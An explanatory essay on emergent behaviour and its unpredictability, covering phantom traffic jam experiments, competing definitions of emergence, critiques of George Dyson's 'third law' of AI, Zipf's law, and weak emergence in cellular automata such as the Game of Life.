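# Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems: Why It Is Hard to Predict and Can Stay So After Discovery

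## What emergent behaviour is, and three ways it can be unpredictable

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that no component shows alone. A system is any set of components, or parts, that affect one another, such as the molecules in a glass of water, the traders in a market or the cars on a road. Physicists, biologists, economists and engineers all use the idea of emergence but disagree about how to define it. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that ranges from superconductors to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property that the individual parts do not have. For example, a lump of gold is shiny, although a single gold atom is not. The lump's mass is not emergent by this definition, because it is only the sum of the atoms' masses.

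If emergence meant only that a whole has properties its parts lack, the term would cover a great deal. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards meet this condition, yet nobody has them in mind when talking about emergence. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle. A single point has no shape, so being a circle is a property of the whole figure, but it follows at once from the fact that all the points are the same distance from a centre. Points do not act on one another, which is one reason to include interaction in the definition. The interesting cases are those where the parts do interact and the whole's properties are hard to derive.

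An agent is a component that decides what to do next based on its surroundings, even if it decides by following a fixed rule. A multi-agent system contains several agents, human or artificial, that affect one another by their actions. The rules can be very simple. *Shockwave traffic jam recreated for first time* (2008), a post on a blog about agent-based modelling, treats each car on a road as an agent that slows down if there is a car close ahead and speeds up if there is not.

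### Two levels, and two strengths of emergence

Those two rules describe the system at the component level, meaning the parts and how they respond to one another. "There is a queue outside the tunnel" describes it at the system level, meaning what the whole does. People often manage well with only the system-level description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a meteorologist, who can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. The levels also depend on the question being asked. As Bedau notes, a cell is the whole when we ask how molecules make a cell, and a part when we ask how cells make an organism.

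*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) formally defines a behaviour as weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating or running the system. Chalmers uses the term more loosely, for anything unexpected given the rules of the parts, and offers the "glider" as an example. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on in the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. Applying this rule repeatedly makes the pattern reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps, although no cell moves and the rule contains nothing about movement.

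A behaviour is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts, even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and found no flourishing research programme that uses it. Apart from consciousness, none of the examples in this section, including traffic, seems to require strong emergence. A system can therefore surprise people badly even when every detail of its behaviour follows from parts they understand.

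Fields differ in what they mean by "strong" and "weak" emergence, which can mislead people who read across them. *Emergence*, an entry by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues in a guide for systems engineers, uses "strong emergence" for behaviour that nobody observes until someone simulates or tests the system, or until it meets an unanticipated situation in operation. Their example is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which shutdowns cascaded through the power grid. A philosopher would call that weak emergence, since nobody supposes that the grid violated the physics of its components.

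### A traffic jam with no obstacle

Drivers sometimes reach the end of a traffic jam and find no accident, roadworks or junction. Researchers call this a phantom traffic jam. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) set out to produce one. They put 22 evenly spaced cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, which gave each car a little over ten metres of road, including its own length. The cars began at about 30 km/h. They told the drivers only to follow the car ahead safely and to try to keep up their cruising speed, and recorded all the cars with a camera at the centre of the circle.

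At first the traffic flowed evenly. Then small differences appeared in the gaps between cars and grew until several drivers had to stop briefly. A snapshot taken three minutes after the initial one shows a jam of five cars. The cars inside it stood still while those outside moved freely at about 40 km/h. The jam itself travelled backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, although no car reversed, because cars left at the front as others joined at the back. The jam therefore stayed the same size while the cars in it kept changing. A jam in a run with 23 cars moved at the same speed, and so did one on a real highway, recorded in a 1967 aerial photograph that the team compared with its traces.

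Sugiyama and colleagues' explanation depends on density, the number of cars per metre of road. Drivers never hold a perfectly steady speed. When one of them slows a little in thin traffic, the gap behind absorbs the disturbance. In dense traffic the next driver has to brake as well, then the one after that, and above a critical density the disturbance grows as it passes from car to car until somebody stops. This critical density is a threshold, a value at which the system's behaviour changes sharply although no component has changed its rules. This can happen without careless drivers. MIT's *Traffic Modeling* describes equations with no random element, in which all drivers obey the same laws, and the even flow still breaks up once the density is high enough.

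Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, went looking for the threshold itself. They hired an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya, marked out a circuit of 314 metres, and ran 19 sessions with between 10 and 40 cars of a single model. The quantity to watch is the flow *q*, the number of cars that pass a fixed point in a given time, which equals density times average speed:

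*q* = *ρv*

While traffic is free, *v* hardly changes, so adding cars raises the flow. On real expressways, once jams form, *v* falls faster than *ρ* rises, so each additional car reduces the flow. In the stadium, traffic ran freely with up to 25 cars and jammed in sessions with 28 or more, which puts the threshold between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The earlier track, with 22 cars in 230 metres, had a density of about 0.096, just above that threshold. Expressway traffic reaches its threshold at about 0.025 cars per metre, but its free speed is 120 km/h, three times that in the stadium, and a driver going three times as fast needs about three times the gap. The lower end of the stadium estimate has little support, since only one of the sessions that the team analysed had 25 cars and the other free-flowing ones had 10 or 12.

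Sending one car round either track would have revealed none of this. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, and today they are usually built around a large language model. Large numbers of them now act in shared environments, but most tests still examine one model at a time. Such a test can reveal a good deal about a single model and still miss behaviour that appears only when many agents interact.

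### Foresight, explanation and forecast

People who call a behaviour unpredictable may have any of three questions in mind: whether anyone foresaw this kind of behaviour, whether people can explain it from the parts once they have seen it, and whether they can forecast the next instance once they have explained it. For the phantom jam, each question has a different answer.

The record on foresight is mixed. Physicists had simulated jams without bottlenecks during the 1990s, and Sugiyama and colleagues used one of those models to choose a density at which the flow on their track should break down. Their prediction was correct. But drivers had been sitting in such jams long before the models existed, and the common belief was that a jam needs a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp or a tunnel. Shalizi (2025), in the notebook *Emergent Properties*, remarks that scientists typically invent a theory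 of the parts to explain something they have already observed in the whole. Whether a behaviour counts as foreseen therefore depends partly on what people happened to notice first, so a failure to foresee it is weak evidence that it could not have been derived.

Researchers have had much more success explaining phantom jams. The ring experiments make it hard to maintain, as some traffic engineers did, that every phantom jam has a bottleneck nobody has found. The Nagoya team removed the pitcher's mound and the artificial turf, and laid grey sheets over the positions of the bases, so that no part of the circuit would look different from the rest. The experiments do not show how many jams on ordinary roads begin without a bottleneck. Sugiyama and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter there, and treat them as the trigger that raises traffic density past the threshold.

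The explanation supports only coarse-grained prediction, meaning prediction of averages, types or ranges of behaviour rather than every detail. Someone who knows the density can expect a jam above the threshold and can say how fast it will travel backwards. But which driver stops first, and when, depends on fluctuations too small to measure beforehand. The time a jam takes to form is also uncertain. The two snapshots in the 2008 paper are three minutes apart, whereas *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam emerged roughly ten minutes after the even start, though the two figures may count from different moments.

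Prediction gets harder near the threshold. With 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues recorded both free and jammed flow at the same density. They interpreted this as metastability, meaning that smooth traffic can persist for a time but a disturbance could cause a jam. Density alone therefore does not determine which of the two an observer will find. On the first day of driving, the drivers were extremely cautious, and the variation in speed did not increase with density as it does on a real expressway. The team excluded that day's data, apart from the warm-up sessions. This was reasonable for locating the threshold, but it means that the threshold applies to cars driven in a certain way. A forecast based on density alone would have been wrong on the first day, when the drivers behaved differently.

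### Failing to deduce, and failing to measure finely enough

McKenzie distinguishes three senses of prediction in the literature on emergence, which correspond fairly well to these questions. Historical prediction means that theorists announced the phenomenon before experimenters found it. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole solely from the properties of the parts and their interactions. Dynamical prediction means forecasting how a system will behave when its rules are already known, and it fails in chaotic systems, where the outcome is sensitive to the exact starting conditions.

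Logical prediction is the contested kind. Karl Popper regarded unpredictability in principle as the salient point of emergence, and the biologist Ernst Mayr included unpredictability in his definition. McKenzie does not follow them. Writers switch between "difficult to predict", "almost impossible to predict" and "possible in principle, but impossible in practice", even though these are different claims. Surprise also varies with the observer.

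The word "solely" also matters. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, has an accepted explanation for simple metals in terms of their electrons, known as BCS theory. The physicists who developed the theory knew what they were trying to explain because experimenters had already discovered superconductivity and measured it in detail. McKenzie calls this "post-diction" and says that it is *sometimes* possible once an emergent property has been discovered, so discovery does not guarantee an explanation.

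The record on states of matter suggests that discovery usually comes before prediction. By McKenzie's account, theorists failed to predict most of the new states that experimenters discovered, including superconductivity, the frictionless flow of liquid helium and quasicrystals, although they knew the laws that the microscopic components obey. Theorists did predict Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases, in which a cloud of atoms settles into one shared quantum state, and topological insulators, which conduct at their surfaces but not inside. In both cases, it helped greatly that they could begin with equations for particles that do not interact. Every successful prediction on McKenzie's list also started from a simplified model rather than a full microscopic description of a material with a particular chemical composition. Prediction was easiest where theorists could initially leave out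 interaction, which is part of the definition of emergent behaviour.

Dynamical unpredictability has a different source, and a better theory of the parts does not remove it. In a chaotic system two almost identical starting states draw apart exponentially. If the initial error of measurement is *δ*₀, then after a time *t* it has grown to about

*δ*(*t*) ≈ *δ*₀ e^(*λt*)

where *λ* is the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that the forecaster cannot tolerate, and solving for the time gives a horizon of (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*₀). The logarithm is the discouraging part. Suppose the error doubles every minute. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely then buys about 3.3 more minutes of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely buys about ten. The forecaster may know every rule perfectly and still be no better off.

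It is debatable whether chaos counts as emergence, since many of the standard chaotic systems have only a few variables. McKenzie includes it because the chaotic behaviour emerges after many repetitions of the rule. The ring experiments show an unstable traffic flow in which a tiny disturbance grows, but they do not show that traffic is chaotic in the strict sense. The practical difficulty of predicting where the next jam will start is much the same.

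Failure to explain a behaviour from its parts and failure to forecast it can each occur without the other. Phantom jams can be explained from their parts, but nobody can forecast exactly when one will start. C. D. Broad, a British philosopher who defended a strong form of emergence in 1925, described the reverse case. According to the 2010 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad held that nobody could deduce an emergent law beforehand from the behaviour of simpler things, and that investigators must wait until they meet an actual instance. They can then use the law like any other to predict and control things. This kind of forecasting requires only that somebody has noticed a regularity. Commuters left home early to avoid the rush-hour jam well before anyone had a model of why it formed.

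## George Dyson's definition of emergence and the objections to it

George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history of ideas about machines, life and mind, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can predict by analysis "at any level simpler than that of the system as a whole". *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010), a programmer's blog post, repeats this definition without naming Dyson. The post applies it to a bond allocation program that would suddenly hang under load because all its threads had started competing for the same resource.

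The definition of emergence comes from George Dyson, a historian of technology who is easy to mistake for his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote about the origins of life. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a set of selections from the book, credits Freeman Dyson with the hypothesis that life began twice, once as metabolism and once as replication.

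In the book, Dyson also calls explanations of emergence "inherently illusory" and says that people can achieve them only "by sleight of hand". He insists that emergence is real, and defines emergent behaviour as "what's left after everything else has been explained".

### A claim about prediction and a claim about explanation

Dyson's definition rules out less prediction than it may seem to. Someone can still predict the behaviour by simulating the whole system in full detail, because that is not working at a simpler level. People who have watched the system many times can also expect it to do the same again. Read this way, the definition is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Dyson does not say, as Bedau does, that the behaviour follows from the parts, but his definition is compatible with that claim.

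Dyson's remark about what is left over, by contrast, is true by definition if "emergent" means "not yet explained", because a behaviour loses the label as soon as somebody explains it. An unsolved crime is likewise unsolved by definition, but a detective can't infer from this whether it will stay unsolved. Dyson's remark therefore gives no evidence about whether people will explain a particular behaviour after they discover it.

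In practice, behaviour can also satisfy one of the two claims without the other. The phantom traffic jam has a good explanation, yet nobody can predict which driver will stop first. That part of the jam's behaviour may fit the definition, but the jam as a whole is no longer "what's left", because it has been explained.

Dyson calls such an explanation illusory. The most charitable reading is that every explanation of a complex system simplifies it and so must leave something out. That is true, but leaving things out does not make an explanation an illusion. The account of the phantom jam is better for omitting the colour of the cars and almost everything about the drivers.

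### What von Neumann said

Dyson bases his case on the idea that a complex network is its own simplest description. He attributes this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose own wording was much more careful.

The idea appears in von Neumann's 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised nerve cells, each of which either fires or stays silent, can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked whether people can always supply such a description, and took recognising a triangle as his example. Three straight lines are easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles with curved or incomplete sides and triangles that consist only of shading. Each case is easy to add, but the description keeps growing. Recognising triangles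 is a tiny part of visual analogy, the general ability to see one shape as like another, and von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a full description of that ability would fill thousands of volumes or millions.

He concluded that, in this domain, a real object might be the simplest description of itself. For example, the shortest statement of what counts as a visual analogy might be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. In the same passage he said he still believed that people needed a new logical theory to understand very complicated automata, including the nervous system, so he evidently did not think that understanding them was hopeless.

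Von Neumann went further in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He said that an automaton's behaviour is easier to describe than the automaton itself only when the automaton is fairly simple. At high levels of complication, "the actual object is simpler than the literary description". He supported this with a theorem he attributed to the logician Kurt Gödel, and admitted that he was twisting it a little. Burks knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann could have meant.

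The same lectures contain a firmer result, Alan Turing's proof that nobody can build an automaton that predicts the behaviour of every other automaton. The proof does not show that any particular machine is unpredictable, and people routinely predict what particular machines will do. Von Neumann therefore left a plausible conjecture about how long a complete description of certain abilities would have to be, with vision as his main example.

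### The third law and its loophole

Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, presents the conjecture as one of three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as whatever it controls. The second is von Neumann's remark without the hedges. Dyson now states that the defining characteristic of a complex system is that it is its own simplest behavioural description. The third is that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Dyson had held this view for over twenty years. Manvar and Zafuta (2011), in *Global Intelligence*, a student essay on his 1997 book, quote a nearly identical sentence from the book and report that Dyson called it the central paradox of artificial intelligence.

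Dyson asserts the third law without arguing for it. Its two halves are logically equivalent, so neither supports the other. "If people can understand it, it is not intelligent" and "if it is intelligent, people cannot understand it" both rule out an intelligent system that somebody understands. The essay's examples mostly concern systems that exert control with nobody in charge. In one of them, drivers report their speed and location in exchange for access to a live traffic map, and the map then begins to direct the traffic. Dyson explains how this works in a few sentences, so the example hardly shows that such systems are beyond understanding.

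An argument for the third law would probably need premises like these:

1. Only a complex system can behave intelligently.
2. A complex system has no complete description simpler than itself.
3. To understand a system is to have a complete description of it that is simpler than the system.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is true by Dyson's definition of "complex", but that definition makes the first harder to establish, because someone would have to show that intelligent systems are complex in Dyson's sense. Von Neumann's triangles give some reason to suspect that vision is complex in this sense.

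The third premise is the weakest. People do not normally need a complete description of something to say that they understand it. A cardiologist understands the heart as a pump without tracking each cell, and can say what will happen if a valve leaks. If "understand" has this ordinary meaning, people can understand an intelligent system well enough to answer some questions about it and not others, and the third law fails. If it means having a complete and simpler description, the law may well be true, but it is much less alarming, because by that standard people do not understand the heart either. Dyson could reply that a partial understanding may miss the behaviour that matters most. This is a good reason to be cautious about particular predictions, but it does not show that the system is too complicated to understand.

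Dyson thinks the third law comforts people who believe there is no need to worry about superhuman machine intelligence until somebody understands intelligence. He then points out the loophole that people can build things they do not understand. This loophole does not depend on the third law, and it has much better support than the law does.

Some of that support is three decades older than the essay. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) describes a simulation of evolution that produced number-sorting programs. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and the programs that sorted most accurately and efficiently were the most likely to survive and combine with others. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands of programs had evolved very efficient sorters. Hillis wrote the simulation but did not understand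 in detail how the sorters worked, and he would have had very little idea how to fix the simulation if it had failed. The sorters are not intelligent by any ordinary standard, so a system can be hard to understand without being intelligent.

Hillis thought that builders still needed some understanding. Manvar and Zafuta quote a recipe for machine intelligence from Dyson's book, which is to make things complicated enough and then wait for something to happen by accident. Hillis had already rejected the similar idea of connecting a large enough network of artificial neurons and hoping that it would start to think. His other example shows how much a little knowledge can achieve. Physicists knew enough about fluids to judge which features a simulation had to keep. The particles in their model all have the same mass and speed, move only along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real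 molecules behave quite differently, but the model produced realistic whirlpools and turbulence because it conserves energy and the number of particles.

Dyson concludes from the loophole that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth". This conclusion is too hasty, because people can sometimes prove that a system has a particular property without understanding how it works. For example, a fixed pattern of comparisons and exchanges sorts every possible list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. This theorem is called the zero-one principle. There are 65,536 such lists of length 16, so a computer can prove in moments that an evolved sorter for 16 numbers is correct, even if nobody can say why it works.

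Von Neumann's triangles provide a better defence of Dyson's conclusion. "Sorted" has a short, exact definition, but "good" may be like "visual analogy", where each clarification lengthens the description without completing it. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is good has to define "good" first. That difficulty is serious, but it concerns the specification and would remain even if people understood the machine perfectly.

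### Surprise and Zipf's law

Many writers define emergence by surprise, or at least make surprise central to it. Dyson's definition does not mention surprise, but it has a related problem, because what people can predict depends on what they know.

Damper, in *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction*, an editorial for a journal issue on complex systems, illustrates the problem with Zipf's law. If someone ranks the words of a long text from the most to the least frequent, the frequency *f* of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank *r*:

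*f* ∝ 1/*r*

The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Zipf, who published the law in 1949, found it so surprising that he took it as a sign of an intelligent principle of least effort that could not operate in inanimate nature. In 1961 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot showed that a "language" produced by hitting typewriter keys at random also obeys the law, and in 1992 Wentian Li gave a very simple proof.

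The reasoning needs only elementary probability. Suppose a typewriter has 26 letters and a space bar, and that each key is equally likely at every stroke. Adding one letter to a word makes that exact word 27 times less likely. It also multiplies the number of possible words of that length by 26. Longer words are therefore rarer, and they come further down the ranking, by almost the same factor at each step. Combining the two gives

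*f* ∝ *r*^(−ln 27 / ln 26) ≈ *r*^(−1.01)

which is very nearly Zipf's law. As Damper puts it, surprise is in the eye of the beholder: what seemed deep to Zipf was a simple consequence of probability theory to Li.

The proof shows that the pattern needs no intelligent cause, but people do not write by hitting keys at random, so it does not explain why real languages follow the law. It is also doubtful that the random version is emergent. Damper quotes the mathematician John Casti, who says that the law emerges from the interaction of words to form sentences, but in randomly typed text the words do not interact. Damper suspects that a better example would be walking, which is not a property of any single muscle, bone or nerve cell and depends on how they work together.

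Even so, the objection is a reason not to apply Dyson's definition with confidence. In 1949 a careful reader of Zipf could have wrongly concluded that no analysis at the level of letters would predict the law. Shalizi makes the general point in his notebook *Emergent Properties* that we can never know a property is emergent, in the sense of unpredictable from the parts, only that we cannot predict it with our current abilities.

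Ronald and Sipper (2001) offer the best defence of surprise as a criterion for emergence. Their test involves a designer, who describes the local interactions in one language, and an observer, who knows the design but describes the system's overall behaviour in another. They concede that people are easily surprised, so they ask how quickly the surprise fades, meaning how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions. This makes emergence a matter of degree and rules out surprise that comes only from inattention. The test still depends on the observer, since the connection between random typing and Zipf's law became much easier to see once Li had published a proof.

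### Can a behaviour be both emergent and explained?

Von Neumann, whose remark inspired Dyson's definition, also supplied one of the best counterexamples to the claim that emergent behaviour is whatever remains unexplained. He wanted to know how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and the equipment to carry out that description, so at first one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last.

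Von Neumann's solution has three components, which sit in a reservoir of spare parts. Machine A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Machine B copies instructions. A controller, C, first has A build the machine that the instructions describe, then has B copy the instructions, and places the copy inside the new machine. If the instructions describe A, B and C together, the result is another complete machine with its own copy of the instructions, which can reproduce in turn. Because the machine both carries out the instructions and copies them, the instructions never have to contain a description of themselves.

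None of the three components can reproduce itself alone, and every step is known. John Holland, a computer scientist who wrote a book on emergence, told Damper in 1999 that the machine "nicely refutes" using surprise to define emergence. He said it was still a great example of emergence, although people now know the machine in detail. If Holland is right, Dyson's second claim is false.

A defender of Dyson could consistently decline to call the machine emergent, but would then also have to exclude phantom traffic jams and superconductivity, which are among the examples that people most want the word to cover. A better defence is that someone who knows only how one machine copies itself cannot predict what a reservoir full of them will do once they start competing for parts. This seems right, but it defends only the claim about prediction, and it changes the question from how the machine reproduces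 to what a population of such machines will do.

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, takes the opposite view from Holland in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He holds that emergence is relative to current models and theories. A quality is emergent until people learn to explain it, and then it becomes "resultant", meaning a straightforward consequence of the parts. Chemists had useful theories of how substances react long before quantum mechanics explained them, so on this view chemistry was emergent and then became resultant.

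Holland and Rushby both accept that people can explain behaviour that once seemed mysterious, and may differ only over whether to keep calling it emergent afterwards. Dyson uses the word much as Rushby does, but is far more pessimistic. Rushby thinks the unexplained part shrinks as theories improve, whereas Dyson thinks the explanations themselves are illusory. The history of chemistry supports Rushby's view.

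Some support for Dyson comes from the same slides, where Rushby also says that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. This is essentially Dyson's second law. If it is true, some of the ignorance is permanent. That can still be consistent with the view that emergence merely reflects the weakness of current theories, because engineers may be able to explain any one quality once they have thought to ask about it, yet lack a simplified model that captures all of them. A stronger reply to Rushby would be a proof that no theory could provide a shortcut for a given system, which is the issue that computational irreducibility raises.

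### Whether the word explains anything

Hillis thought that emergence owed much of its popularity to its vagueness. It offers people who fear mechanistic explanations of the mind "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", he said, because they can accept that thought has physical causes while maintaining that nobody could ever trace them. He added that the concept by itself offers no guidance on how to build an intelligent system and no insight into why one would work. The philosopher John Heil makes a similar charge in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, arguing that the word masks ignorance and leads people to mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality.

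Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asked people who find the word useful to say what is *not* emergent. Nearly everything larger than a particle arises from the interaction of smaller things. If the word applies to all of it, calling intelligence emergent adds nothing to saying that brains have parts. *Emergence Spirals*, an online essay from 2025, concedes that people can overuse the word but denies that everything qualifies. It reserves "emergent" for cases where the whole is more complex than the sum of its parts and has more in common with some large-scale thing than with its own components. An eye qualifies because, although it is a collection of cells like a toe, it works more like a camera. This definition excludes a good deal, but two people would need a way to measure whether a whole is more complex than the sum of its parts before they could be sure of agreeing on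 a case.

The critics are right that calling something emergent does not explain it. But the word can still be useful as a classification, because it helps an investigator decide where to look. Someone who calls a traffic jam emergent is proposing that it results from how ordinary drivers respond to each other, not from a hidden obstacle or a single bad driver. That could have turned out to be false, and the ring-road experiments tested it. The explanation itself came from physicists' models of traffic. Dyson's remarks about explanation are more open to the critics' objection than most uses of the word, since they suggest that such models could produce only an illusion of explanation.

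### The part of Dyson's definition that survives

Shalizi has proposed a definition that nearly reverses Dyson's. Under this definition, one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and allows more efficient prediction. Roughly, this means that a forecaster learns more about the future for each bit of information kept about the past. Shalizi proved that thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics in this sense for a simple gas. Following every molecule would require an astronomical amount of information, whereas a few quantities such as pressure and temperature are enough to predict how the gas as a whole will behave.

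Dyson associates emergence with behaviour that simple descriptions fail to capture, while Shalizi associates it with cases where a simple description works unusually well. Both can be right about the same system, because they are concerned with different facts about it. For example, the pressure of the gas is easy to predict even though the path of one molecule is not. The flaw in Dyson's definition is that it applies "cannot be predicted" to a behaviour as a whole, without specifying which facts about it are to be predicted or how precisely.

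With that addition, the first claim is worth keeping. A system is unpredictable in Dyson's sense, *with respect to a particular question*, if nobody can answer that question in advance by analysing anything simpler than the whole system, whether that means its components one at a time or a condensed model of the whole. The definition no longer implies anything about whether people can explain the behaviour afterwards, and it does not require anyone to be surprised. As Shalizi warns, unless someone proves that no simpler analysis could work, we can say only that nobody has found one yet.

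The cars on the circular track show why we have to specify what we want to predict. A model far simpler than 22 human drivers was enough to predict that a jam would form, so the jam was predictable in Dyson's sense. Which car will stop first may be unpredictable, since nobody has found a simpler way to find out than to let the drivers set off and watch.

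## Behaviour that can be found only by running the system

Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires that no shortcut to predicting the behaviour exist, whether or not anybody has looked for one. Mathematicians have proved results of roughly this strength for some very simple systems, but those results still allow a good deal of prediction.

### Deriving a behaviour by simulation

Suppose that *x*ₜ is the state of every component at step *t*, that *e*ₜ is whatever reaches the system from outside during that step, and that *D* is the rule for getting from one step to the next:

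*x*ₜ₊₁ = *D*(*x*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Let *P* be a property of the whole system, such as containing a traffic jam. In 1997, Bedau defined *P* as weakly emergent if we can derive it from the starting state *x*₀, the sequence of outside influences and *D*, but only by simulation. Simulating means working out *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on in order, and checking each for *P*. The balance of a savings account with starting balance *b* and a fixed annual interest rate *r* is not weakly emergent, because *b*(1 + *r*)^*t* gives the balance after *t* years without anyone working out the years in between.

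The later version, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, requires that *P* be a property no single component could have, and that the whole consist only of its components. Bedau also concedes there that weak emergence comes in degrees. Some properties have a shortcut in principle but still require simulation in practice, and others would need a simulation too long for anyone to finish.

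In both versions, whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. If someone discovered a formula for a property, people would learn that it had never been weakly emergent. This avoids the problem that Zipf's law caused for Dyson's definition, where whether something counted as emergent seemed to depend on the observer.

The definition also concerns the steps needed to derive the behaviour, not the time they take. Bedau imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human. It would still have to go through every step, but it might finish long before the real system did and so give a perfect forecast.

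Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition is too broad. A random-looking scatter of cells may also require simulation, but people don't want to call it "emergent". Berenstain would also require the system-level state to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell. This may exclude less than it seems to, since "start with these five cells and apply the rule 500 times" is already a short description of the result, even if the result looks messy. The broader definition is more useful for forecasting, because a patternless outcome is no easier to predict than a patterned one.

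### Five cells and 1,103 steps

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, has only two rules, which are applied to all the cells at once. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a horizontal row of three cells that are on, the two end cells have one neighbour each and switch off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three neighbours each and switch on. The row becomes a column, and by the same reasoning the column becomes a row again. Since the pattern repeats every two steps, working out the first two is enough to know that it will be the same at step one million as at the start.

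The R-pentomino has only two more cells. Here are its first three steps, with # for on:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3
. . . .    . . . .    . . # .    . # # .
. . # #    . # # #    . # # .    . # # #
. # # .    . # . .    # . . #    # . . #
. . # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

At the start, the cell in the middle of the pattern has four neighbours on, so it switches off. The two off cells diagonally to its left have three each, so they switch on. That leaves six cells on. The next two steps give seven and nine, but the fourth gives eight, so the pattern does not grow steadily.

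Some patterns grow for ever. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives the example of a "glider gun", which emits a new glider every 30 steps. The first few steps of the R-pentomino don't show whether it will do the same, and people found out by running it. It changes irregularly and emits gliders, and Bedau reports that it settles after 1,103 steps. Apart from the departing gliders, the still and blinking patterns that remain just fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

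To prove that the growth has stopped, someone must run the simulation and also recognise that the remaining patterns only repeat and that the gliders will never hit anything. The same sort of reasoning works for the row of three, but here it becomes possible only after 1,103 steps.

Unlike Life, the cellular automaton called rule 90 has a shortcut. A cellular automaton is any grid of cells that update by a fixed local rule. In rule 90, the cells form a single row, and a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The effects of different starting cells can be worked out separately and then added together, with pairs cancelling. After 1,024 steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start, so its state can be found without working out the steps in between.

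In the Game of Life, nobody can calculate the effect of each starting cell separately and add the results, because one more neighbour can switch a cell on, keep it on or switch it off, depending on how many others there are. After 1,103 steps, the state of one cell may depend on any of nearly 4.9 million starting cells. This does not prove that the R-pentomino has no shortcut, and Bedau says only that there is no alternative to running it "as far as anyone knows".

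### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, introduced the term "computationally irreducible" for a process whose outcome nobody can compute in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Wolfram argues that computing the outcome faster requires a more sophisticated computation than the one the system performs. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can run any program given the right starting state. If no physical device can compute more than a universal computer can, as Wolfram expects, then nobody can build a device that predicts every such system faster than the system runs.

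To find the state of the row of three at step 1,000,000, someone only has to read the seven-digit step number and check whether it is even. Finding the state of an irreducible system at the same step takes about a million steps of work. Adding a digit to the step number makes that work ten times longer but barely lengthens the check for the row of three.

Wolfram conjectured that irreducibility is common in physics and that reducible systems may be the exception. The paper describes the more complex automata in its figures as only "probably" irreducible.

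The idea is also hard to define exactly. Computers of different designs take different numbers of steps to do the same job, and a method that passes through slightly altered versions of every intermediate state is hardly a shortcut. Zwirn therefore calls a function irreducible if every way of computing its *n*th value has to pass through close approximations of all the earlier values. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that proving such a function exists was still an open problem.

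Langton's ant shows how little people may be able to foresee from a rule they know completely. The ant moves on a grid of black and white squares. At each step it turns left on a white square or right on a black one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. It wanders, apparently at random, for about 10,000 steps, then travels in a straight line, repeating a pattern of 104 steps for ever. In Zwirn's view, a mathematician who had never seen the ant run could not say where it would end up without simulating it. Anyone who has seen the straight line can forecast the next 104 steps.

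### What no general method can decide

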